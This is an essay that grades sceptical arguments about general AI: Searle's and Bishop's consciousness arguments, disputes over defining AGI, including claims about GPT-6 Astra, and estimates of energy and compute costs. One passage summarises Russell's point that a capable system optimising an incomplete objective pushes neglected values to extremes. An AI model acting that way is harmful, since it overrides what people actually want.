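In the 2014 review, Searle also distinguished between "observer independent" and "observer relative" things. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the distinction with everyday examples. Mountains and molecules are observer independent because they exist whatever anybody thinks about them, while money and marriage are observer relative because they exist only if people treat certain things as money or marriage. Searle thought that computation by machines was observer relative. When a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really happens in that person's mind. When a pocket calculator does it, only a series of electrical changes happens independently of observers, and people interpret those changes as addition.

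Searle took the same view of information. After Floridi wrote to complain about the review, Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that information exists either in conscious thought or in things such as books and temperature gauges, where it depends on conscious minds.

This argument is more radical than the Chinese room, in which Searle accepts that the machine runs a program and denies only that this is enough for understanding. If computation is always relative to an observer, then, as Preston points out, nobody could ever discover that a brain or anything else is a computer in its own right. Searle applied the point to chess, arguing that only Kasparov literally played in the 1997 match, because Deep Blue wasn't conscious of the board or of anything else. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) objects that this is a quibble about words. If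 engineers used such circuits to build a machine that could argue with Searle about whether it was intelligent, it would hardly matter what people called its electrical changes.

Searle accepted that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine. He compared building an artificial brain to building an artificial heart. An artificial heart pumps blood even though it contains no muscle, while a computer model of a heart pumps none. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce whatever causes consciousness in real brains, perhaps in very different materials. He added that nobody knew how much of the brain's biochemistry was essential.

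### Bishop's "humanity gap"

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, argued that computers will never replicate all human cognitive abilities, because they lack consciousness, genuine understanding and mathematical insight.

His argument about consciousness, "Dancing with Pixies", starts by supposing that a robot has a sensation because its program passes through a certain series of states. A rock also passes through a series of physical states, and afterwards anyone can pair these with the program's states. If the series is all that matters, then the rock had the sensation too, and so did ordinary objects like cups of tea. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that programs do not produce sensations. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, objected that running a program involves more than one series of states. The robot would have done something else if its input had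 been different, whereas the pairing with the rock covers only the input that occurred. Bishop has answered that what a robot would have done can't affect what it feels now.

Bishop based his argument about understanding on Searle's Chinese room. In 2012 a Google network learned to detect cats by processing 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube. Bishop thought it understood cats no better than the man in Searle's room understood Chinese. He cited experiments in which such networks mislabelled pictures after changes that people could not see.

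His argument about mathematical insight draws on the physicist Roger Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem. Any consistent formal system F that can express basic arithmetic has a true statement G that it cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind is not F or any other such system. The usual objection is that the mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. Nobody can see whether a system as complicated as a large program is consistent.

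Bishop expected computers to keep improving at tasks such as chess, driving and weather forecasting. But he thought there would always be a "humanity gap", and that a person working with an AI system would remain more powerful than the system alone.

### Three claims that sound alike

Searle and Bishop's arguments mix up three claims:

- **The consciousness claim:** a machine cannot be conscious, or at least not just by running a program.
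- **The intelligence claim:** without consciousness, nothing is really intelligent.
- **The performance claim:** without consciousness, a machine cannot do what people do as well as they do it.

Only the performance claim predicts anything an employer or forecaster could observe. Someone could accept the other two claims and still expect a machine to outperform people at every office job next year.

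| | Can running a program make a machine conscious? | Can an unconscious machine be intelligent? | Can it perform as well as people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No | No | Yes in principle, "perhaps impossible in practice" |
| Bishop | No | No | No, there will always be a gap |
| Winfield | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | Takes no stand | Yes, by his definition | Takes no stand |

Searle told Almond that engineers could, in theory, build something that acted just as a person does but had no inner life. Penrose disagreed because he thought brains rely on physics that no computer can simulate, so a computer would get even the behaviour wrong. Winfield sided with Searle on this point, conceding that a smart robot need not be conscious. Searle attacked Floridi for exaggerating what machines are, but Floridi called smart technologies no cleverer than a toaster and said in the same sentence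 that they outperform people in ever more tasks.

Bishop needs to show that computers will fall short of human performance, and the Chinese room can't support that claim. Searle's thought experiment assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it gives no reason to expect worse ones. Of Bishop's three arguments, only the one from Penrose is about what computers can do.

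### Russell, Bostrom and Hibbard reply

Most of Searle's critics replied that he was answering a different question. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he meant how well a decision's expected results meet the objective the designers specified. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable system will often push that thing to an extreme, and its owners, like King Midas, will get what they asked for rather than what they wanted.

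Searle would probably have answered that a machine makes no decisions, that people interpret its electrical changes as decisions, and that whoever designed it is to blame for any harm. Russell could accept this and replace "decisions" with "outputs" throughout without weakening his argument or any forecast of when the outputs will be better than human decisions.

In the book under review, Bostrom had defined superintelligence by its performance and called the definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have real thoughts but said the question seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle did not mention either passage, as MIRI noted. Searle might have replied that Bostrom should then have avoided the word "intelligence", and that a machine with no real motives cannot turn against anybody. MIRI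 asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls. That person would want to know how good Deep Blue's moves were, and wouldn't care whether it was literally playing chess.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, wrote that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Computers that drive cars can already hurt people, and later ones might run the entire world economy. Searle had anticipated part of this in the review, where he wrote that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. He insisted on consciousness only for malice. So he could have agreed with Hibbard that a badly designed machine might kill a great many people without malice, and the two did not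 disagree about what machines would be able to do.

In 2010, Chalmers proposed avoiding the dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour for the sake of the argument. He argued that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. A commenter on Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) quotes Chalmers's proposal and criticises Searle for comparing a human mind with a laptop's spell-checker and then drawing a conclusion about every possible computer.

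### Tasks that were supposed to need understanding

Searle's 1980 paper was about programs that answered questions on short stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, so a reader has to infer the answer from knowing how people behave in restaurants. Language models now routinely answer such questions about stories nobody prepared for them. In typed conversation they come close to the perfect rule book Searle imagined, so his view that the behaviour was possible in principle has held up better than his suspicion that it might be impossible in practice.

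Bishop held both the performance claim and the consciousness claim, and this shows that one of them is wrong. If the models aren't conscious, then unconscious machines already match people at many tasks in text and code, and the performance claim has failed for those tasks. If the models are conscious, the performance claim survives but the consciousness claim is false. AI systems have also since proved theorems, which is particularly hard to reconcile with his view that computers would lack mathematical insight.

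His prediction about people working with machines is easier to check. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People improved the results when they were better than the AI system at the task and worsened them when the system was better. The prediction has therefore failed as a rule for every task, but it can't yet be decided for human work as a whole, because people still contribute a great deal that AI systems can't.

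Bishop also discussed a case from a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, while a robot might detect only a running person and two armed ones. A current language model can explain from a written description of this scene that the mother is afraid and the children are playing. Working this out from cameras in a few seconds would be much harder for an armed robot, so success on the written version is weak evidence that a robot could do it reliably. The performance claim therefore remains open for some physical work, though a robot might fail for reasons other than a lack of consciousness.

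The intelligence claim gets the mark "not yet decidable" for a different reason. The claim is about how to use a word, so no experiment could settle it.

### Machine consciousness in 2025 and 2026

Searle died in September 2025 (Quillette, *Do Androids Dream?*, 2025). By then, the scientific debate about conscious machines had become much more active. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) find broad agreement that current AI systems are not conscious, but far less agreement about why.

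The dominant view of recent decades is computational functionalism, the idea that the right kind of computation produces consciousness in any hardware. Its supporters disagree about which kind is right. Global workspace theorists, for example, think a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. On that theory, whether an AI system is conscious depends on how it passes information around.

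The main rival is biological naturalism, Searle's name for his own view. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a current version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Seth holds that consciousness is tied to being alive, because its function is to regulate a body that must work to keep existing. On this view, a language model has no such body and nothing at stake, but artificial consciousness would become more likely if systems became more lifelike and had richer streams of information connecting them with the world. A third group of theorists thinks consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside the hardware, so two machines could run the same program and differ in consciousness.

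Klatzmann and Doerig ask which kinds of biological naturalism anyone could test. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way. Some biological naturalists would say that the patient's consciousness has changed or disappeared, because the chip is not alive. But the patient would still report being conscious and would behave as before in every experiment, so no evidence could support this claim. The view becomes testable if its supporters say that information processing in living tissue has a feature that chips can't reproduce. They would then have to show that the feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any feature meets both conditions. Searle's position has the same problem as the untestable version, because he accepted that an unconscious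 machine could in principle behave exactly like a person.

Seth also co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a 14-author report that tries to put the competing theories into one framework. It sorts the theories by the level of description that each treats as critical: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, or its relation to its environment. Users of the report's model first enter how much credence they give each level, then how well a system meets the indicators there, and the model combines these into one probability that the system is conscious. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and it depends as much on how users divide their credence among the levels as on how they read the evidence. The report warns against treating the result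 as a measured probability.

In November 2026, *Against Coercion* (2026) still described the question as highly contested. The consciousness claim is therefore not yet decidable either.

### Why an argument from principle gives no date

If Searle was right that no program will ever be conscious, that was as true in 1980 and 2014 as it will be in 2100. Evidence favours a late date for general AI over an early one only if we would be more likely to see it in a world where the date is late. The answer to whether manipulating symbols can produce meaning is the same in both worlds, so it favours neither date. If Bishop's performance claim were sound, it would support the forecast that digital computers will never reach general intelligence, which is different from the forecast that they won't for fifty years.

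Some people did argue that general AI was far off because consciousness would be hard to build. Brooks thought that "sentient volitional intelligence" was enormously hard to build, and a contributor to Edge, an online magazine of scientific essays, wrote that the gap between existing programs and conscious understanding was far more complex than experts assumed. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, set out the reasoning most clearly. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he accepts that silicon might be capable of consciousness but argues that nobody has any idea how to build it, because nobody understands the physics of consciousness.

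This argument is about timing, but it also assumes that general AI would need consciousness, which is the performance claim again, and that engineers would have to understand consciousness before they could produce it. Allen and Greaves made the same assumption about cognition. Levine acknowledges that consciousness might emerge from complex information processing, but he wants a reason to believe this, given that a mouse feels fear and his MacBook apparently does not. Chandaria and colleagues offer some support for the possibility. They regard intelligence and consciousness as separate in principle, but find that general intelligence seems to need many of the features that theorists associate with consciousness. Developers could therefore build these features without intending to, so even a real need for consciousness might not delay general AI much.

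Searle's intuitions do suggest a forecast about which approach would succeed first, though not about when. Suppose two teams try to build a machine that converses like a person, one with ordinary software and the other with brain-like components. If only the brain-like machine could really understand, and if understanding is easier to achieve than to fake, the second team should finish first. In 2014 it was too early to judge. Ordinary software has since succeeded, at least for typed conversation, and nobody has built a comparable machine from brain-like components.

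## The argument that general intelligence has no clear definition

Searle and his critics were partly arguing about how to use the word "intelligence". Other sceptics thought the word had no clear definition. Winfield had asked what "as smart as humans" means, and between 2014 and 2017 Rodney Brooks, Roger Schank and Kevin Kelly each devoted an essay to similar doubts.

### Brooks, Schank and Kelly

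In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) called "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words into which people pack many meanings. Such words encourage what Brooks called confusing performance with competence. A person who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, pick it up and feed it, so people naturally assume that a machine that produces the same label has some of these abilities too. Brooks thought this confusion led people to grossly overestimate what machines could do then and what they would do in the next few decades.

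His other example was chess. Programs could beat any human player, but they couldn't explain why a type of move was good, or teach anyone except by playing. Brooks wrote that the network that labelled the photograph had not learned how a baby's parts fit together, so a collage of eyes and feet could fool it, and that it could not locate the baby in the picture. The point about location was already slightly out of date, because by 2014 researchers had networks that drew boxes around objects. Still, most of his description was accurate, and it was a fair warning against reading too much into one test result. Current models can describe such a collage and discuss a chess move in words, but these abilities don't show that a machine could pick up a baby.

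Brooks's claims about timing are less confident than his essay sounds. He wrote that nobody knew how hard the remaining research would be or how long it would take. But he ended by comparing people who feared AI to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and concludes that warp drives are just around the corner. He assumed in this comparison that the remaining distance was enormous, which he needed to show.

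Schank's group at Yale had written the story programs that Searle attacked in 1980. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schank (2014) proposed renaming the field "the attempt to get computers to do really cool stuff". He wrote that a machine just like a person will never exist. His example was a chess computer, which never has a bad day because of a hangover or a quarrel at home. He had recently judged the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, and needed about 30 seconds to tell the computer from the person.

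Schank is probably right that nobody will build a machine with a hangover, but a general AI doesn't need one. A machine could fall short of his standard forever and still do most people's jobs. He also made a more definite prediction, that nobody will ever have a friendly household robot capable of deep, meaningful conversation. Nobody has that robot yet, but programs have come much closer to that kind of conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time.

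Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the most ambitious version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He objected to diagrams, like one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that place animals, people and machines along a single line. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that AI systems will be different from people rather than above them.

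Kelly also argued that design always involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't outperform specialised ones. This claim is testable, and it has held only partly. General-purpose language models have overtaken many programs built for a single language task, because they are much larger and learn from far more text. But a dedicated chess program still beats them at chess. Kelly also complained that nobody had a measure on which AI was improving exponentially. Evaluators now have one, the length of the tasks a system can complete.

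### Attempts at a definition

In 1950, Turing proposed a test to avoid defining thought. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that a graduate student, Mark Gubrud, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years afterwards, when Goertzel wanted a name for systems that weren't limited to one task. Goertzel's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" and the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems", but he did not specify the degree or the problems.

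In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter offered something more exact. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", in the words that Todd quotes in *Do we already have AGI?*, and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

In the formula, π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has four times the weight of one with a 12-bit program. The formula combines any number of separate abilities into a single score. But no procedure can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The formula also sets no level at which an agent becomes "general".

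Kelly's objection is partly right. If one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, which one counts as more intelligent can depend on how a researcher chooses to weight the tasks. Psychologists have a partial answer for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the AI debate has largely ignored this research. Machines needn't follow the human pattern, since a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but can't do a vocabulary test.

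But the objection doesn't apply to a system that is better than people at everything, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring system. Bostrom defined superintelligence in nearly these terms, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Kelly predicted that no single machine would ever do everything better than people, but the fact that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't support that prediction. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also found his case unconvincing.

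### What follows from a vague word

People have concluded from the vagueness of "AGI" that nobody can check forecasts of it, and also that it is far off. The second conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1880 someone had predicted the first skyscraper within ten years, and a sceptic had replied that nobody could say what a skyscraper was. The sceptic would have had a point about checking, because historians still argue over whether the Home Insurance Building in Chicago, finished in 1885, was the first. But builders put up taller and taller buildings over the next decade without settling the definition.

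The developers of language models aimed at better text prediction, which they could measure, and got broad abilities as well. They didn't have to describe general intelligence first, as a defender of the argument might claim engineers must. Brooks made a good point that a vague word can make AGI seem nearer than it is, but correcting that mistake only removes a bad reason for expecting AGI soon, without giving a reason to expect it late. The argument from vagueness therefore failed as evidence about timing, and it would have failed even if AI had made no progress after 2015.

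### Has AGI arrived?

The other conclusion, about checking, was tested in 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI its chips. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

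Huang had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang thought an AI could already do this, though he added that the company needn't stay that valuable. Kahn reports that later in the interview Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

Astra meets some definitions and not others:

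| Standard | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Does open-ended tasks that nobody trained it for | Yes |
| Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Yes in one set of games, unknown elsewhere |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No published score |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford proposed the first standard in 2023, and thought that the language models of the time already met it. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The last standard comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Astra can't do physical work, and its results on computer work are uneven. The scores OpenAI published include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

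The second standard comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, an AI system has to work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Astra scored 62.7% overall when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Early news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by another OpenAI model, Sol, which had taken the test with only its notes. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, was still an enormous jump, as The Next Web wrote in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI, because the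 games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed the third standard. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and made each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave no scores for newer models.

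Even when people agree on which abilities to test, the total depends on how they combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks these scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that strength in one area can't make up for a complete lack of another. In general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100 in four areas and 0 in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average is 80, but the geometric mean is 6.3, and would be 0 without a small adjustment for the zero. A strict geometric mean, without that adjustment, also lowers GPT-5's total across its ten main scores from 57% to 0%. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested a similarly demanding rule, that an AGI must at least match the median adult in every one of ten mental faculties.

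Some of the people who made the term popular reject the claims for Astra. Goertzel told Musser that it did his work faster but had no creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This doesn't answer Goertzel's criticism, because a more capable unreleased model had found the proof and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done.

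Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI against five families of definitions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only the definitions based on task performance supported it. He argues that phrases such as "better than the average human" don't specify which people, which tasks or what conditions are meant. People can therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. The criticism that nobody can check forecasts of AGI has largely held up, but it applies equally to the sceptics' own forecasts, including Etzioni's prediction that human-level intelligence would not arrive by 2035.

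### Contracts and forecasting questions

OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 partnership allowed Microsoft to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", so a lot of money depended on when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to deal with this. Their 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but this definition could include a narrow product that was very popular and would exclude a brilliant system that lost money. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to be the end of the clause.

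Forecasters can avoid much of the difficulty by writing down a test. Kapor and Kurzweil did so for their 2002 bet, in which three judges will each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The forecasting site Metaculus did the same with *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, a single system must, among other things, pass a Loebner Prize-style Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

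In July 2025 the forecasters' median date for this was May 2027. By October 2026 it was September 2027, according to Metaculus, although AI had improved greatly in between. The question's wording may explain the later date. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, so somebody would have to organise a comparable contest and try one system on all the tasks. The question is precise enough to answer, but it may measure how soon anyone runs the test rather than how soon a machine could pass it. The site's harder question, about the first "general AI system", had a median of November 2030.

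### Moving the goalposts

Optimists complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser writes that the field redrew the boundary between machines and people after machines succeeded at chess and Go, and again after the rise of chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include some prominent sceptics, also call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

The usual reply is that the old tests were poor measures. In the 1960s a program called Eliza, which mostly turned people's remarks back into questions, persuaded some users that it understood them. Deep Blue played chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. A machine that can't learn chess lacks something that people have, but playing chess well doesn't show that it can do anything else. People who expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent had misjudged what chess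 requires, and they were right to correct that mistake.

This reply is much more convincing from someone who gave it before the machine passed. ARC Prize did, warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus's case is more disputed. He complained that Huang's post contained "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused him of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The bet came first, by several months, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that they set a higher standard than the definition Marcus had signed.

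People who say AGI has arrived can also shift the definition, in their case by making it easier to meet. A definition that requires a company briefly worth $1 billion is much easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter.

### What people use instead of the word

The Marcus–Brundage bet is one alternative to arguing about "AGI". It lists ten tasks, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. In the summer of 2026, before Astra, Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do (*Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). A list like this makes most of the disagreement specific, although judges could still argue about what deserves a Pulitzer.

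Other researchers name particular stages. Todd describes those used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An "automated coder" could replace all the software engineers on an AGI project, a "superhuman AI researcher" could take over the research as well, and a later system would match the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Holden Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" only by its effect, a change in society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Evaluators also measure work directly. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI systems on paid freelance projects.

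Precise measures can also mislead. The sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad measure of intelligence is worse than none, and compares it to measuring happiness by counting smiles. It says that no benchmark score, even 100%, could show that a system is an AGI. Yet it also cites low scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of slow progress, describing the results of successive GPT models as mostly a flat line. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Even if a high score on this test can't show that a system is an AGI, a low one may still show that it lacks something, but the next model's score can make that evidence out of date.

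Separate measures are most useful when the abilities arrive at different times. Todd thinks AI may be able to automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. A forecaster who agrees needs to give at least two dates, because "AGI by 2030" could refer to either milestone.

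## The argument from cost, energy and computing power

Between 2014 and 2019, some critics argued that general AI would take more money, energy or computing power than anyone could supply, even if the goal was clear enough and engineers might find a way to reach it. Alan Winfield estimated the energy needed to evolve a mind inside a computer, and the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated the power needed to run one. Others pointed out that chips were improving more slowly than before, or argued that training costs were rising so fast that companies would soon have to stop. These arguments contain numbers, which makes them easier to grade than arguments about consciousness or definitions.

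### The energy needed to evolve a mind

Winfield saw three routes to human-equivalent AI. People could design it, copy it from the brain or let it evolve. In artificial evolution, a program creates a population of simulated creatures, tests each one, keeps the best and fills the next generation with varied copies of them. Nobody has to understand how the winners work, so the method seemed to get around the ignorance that Allen and Greaves had described. Chalmers had suggested in 2010 that AI might arise this way and then keep improving, but Winfield wanted to show that evolving it would cost too much.

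His conference paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, gives a simple formula:

E = g × p × e

Here e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature, p is the number of creatures in each generation, and g is the number of generations. For a creature with a brain as complex as a person's, Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, put e at 10^14 kilojoules, which is 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule, or EJ, is 10^18 joules). He multiplied this by one million to cover the size of the populations, the number of generations, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and the many runs that would fail. He called that factor very optimistic. The total is:

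0.1 EJ × 1,000,000 = 100,000 EJ

The world used about 539 EJ in 2010. At that rate, the project would need as much energy as the world uses in 186 years, which Winfield rounded to 200.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.0011 EJ. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year later Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. Winfield's total is about 90 million times larger. Each of his million tests would use about 90 times as much energy as training Grok 4. Developers also use several times as much compute on experiments as on the final run, but including it would barely narrow a gap of this size. Since Grok 4 isn't an AGI by most definitions, the ratio compares the energy use of two methods and can't be used to estimate how much energy an AGI would take.

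Winfield's figure for e may also be far too high by his own method. His paper describes evolving a controller of about 100 artificial neurons for a simple robot, with 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations. The whole run uses about 9,000 kJ, or 0.09 kJ for each of its 100,000 tests. He suggests that a brain of human complexity would need 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy. He doesn't show how he reached 10^14 kJ, but multiplying 9,000 kJ by 10^10 gives about that. If this is what he did, he scaled up the energy for a whole run instead of a single test, and the factor of one million then counted many of the tests twice. Starting from 0.09 kJ, the same steps give about 1 EJ, which the world uses in less than a day. Winfield could reply that testing a mind takes much longer than testing a simple robot, perhaps years of simulated childhood, and that this would push the total back up, though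 nobody knows by how much.

Developers instead trained neural networks. Artificial evolution runs a whole test to get one score for one creature, then varies the next generation at random. Training corrects every weight in each round, so a network with 100 billion weights gets 100 billion corrections at a time. A language model also learns from text people have already written, so it doesn't have to repeat the history that produced those people. Winfield's narrow claim, that artificial evolution would not deliver general AI, has held so far. But it gives little reason to think that general AI was far off, because he listed two other routes to it.

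### The power needed to run one

Krauss (2015) reasoned in *What, Me Worry?* that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity then used. A brain needs about 10 watts, so computers were less energy-efficient by a factor of 10^12, or about 40 doublings. The number of calculations computers could do per watt had been doubling every three years, so they would take 120 years to catch up, until about 2135.

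Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that this method "will give you any answer you want", depending on how many operations one assumes a brain performs. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, his average for the computers of the time, 10 terawatts would pay for 4 × 10^20 operations a second. The estimates of the brain's capacity that AI Impacts had collected had a median of 10^18. Graphics chips, which do most AI training, needed only about a billionth of a joule per operation. With those two figures the machine needs

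10^18 × 10^−9 = 10^9 watts

or one gigawatt, which is 10,000 times less than Krauss thought.

A gigawatt is still 100 million times what a brain uses, and on Krauss's reasoning computers would have to close that gap too. But a thinking machine can be less efficient than a brain as long as somebody can afford to run it. In a later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield calculated that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which won its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, used about 50,000 times as much energy as he did during one of their games. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026.

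Sandberg also thought it was wrong to assume that a machine and a person need the same energy for the same task. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it almost instantly. On Ostrovsky's figures, a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 10-watt brain uses that much in under four minutes, and many people would need longer than that to write the answer. Agents use substantially more energy because they process longer inputs and produce longer outputs, but Krauss's premise still failed by many orders of magnitude for this kind of work.

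### Slower chips and bigger bills

Winfield had said that Moore's law would not help, because raw computing power is useless without a design. Other people worried that Moore's law was ending, and they had some evidence. Over the long run, the price of a calculation had fallen tenfold about every four years, but by 2018 recent figures suggested it was falling tenfold only every twelve years.

By then the growth of AI no longer depended mainly on cheaper chips. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, later known as "AI and Compute", estimated how many calculations went into training prominent systems. The number had grown 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, between AlexNet, which won the image recognition contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Researchers had kept finding ways to use more chips at once and had been willing to pay for them. OpenAI accepted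 that cost would eventually end this growth, but argued that "absolute limits remain far away" because the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

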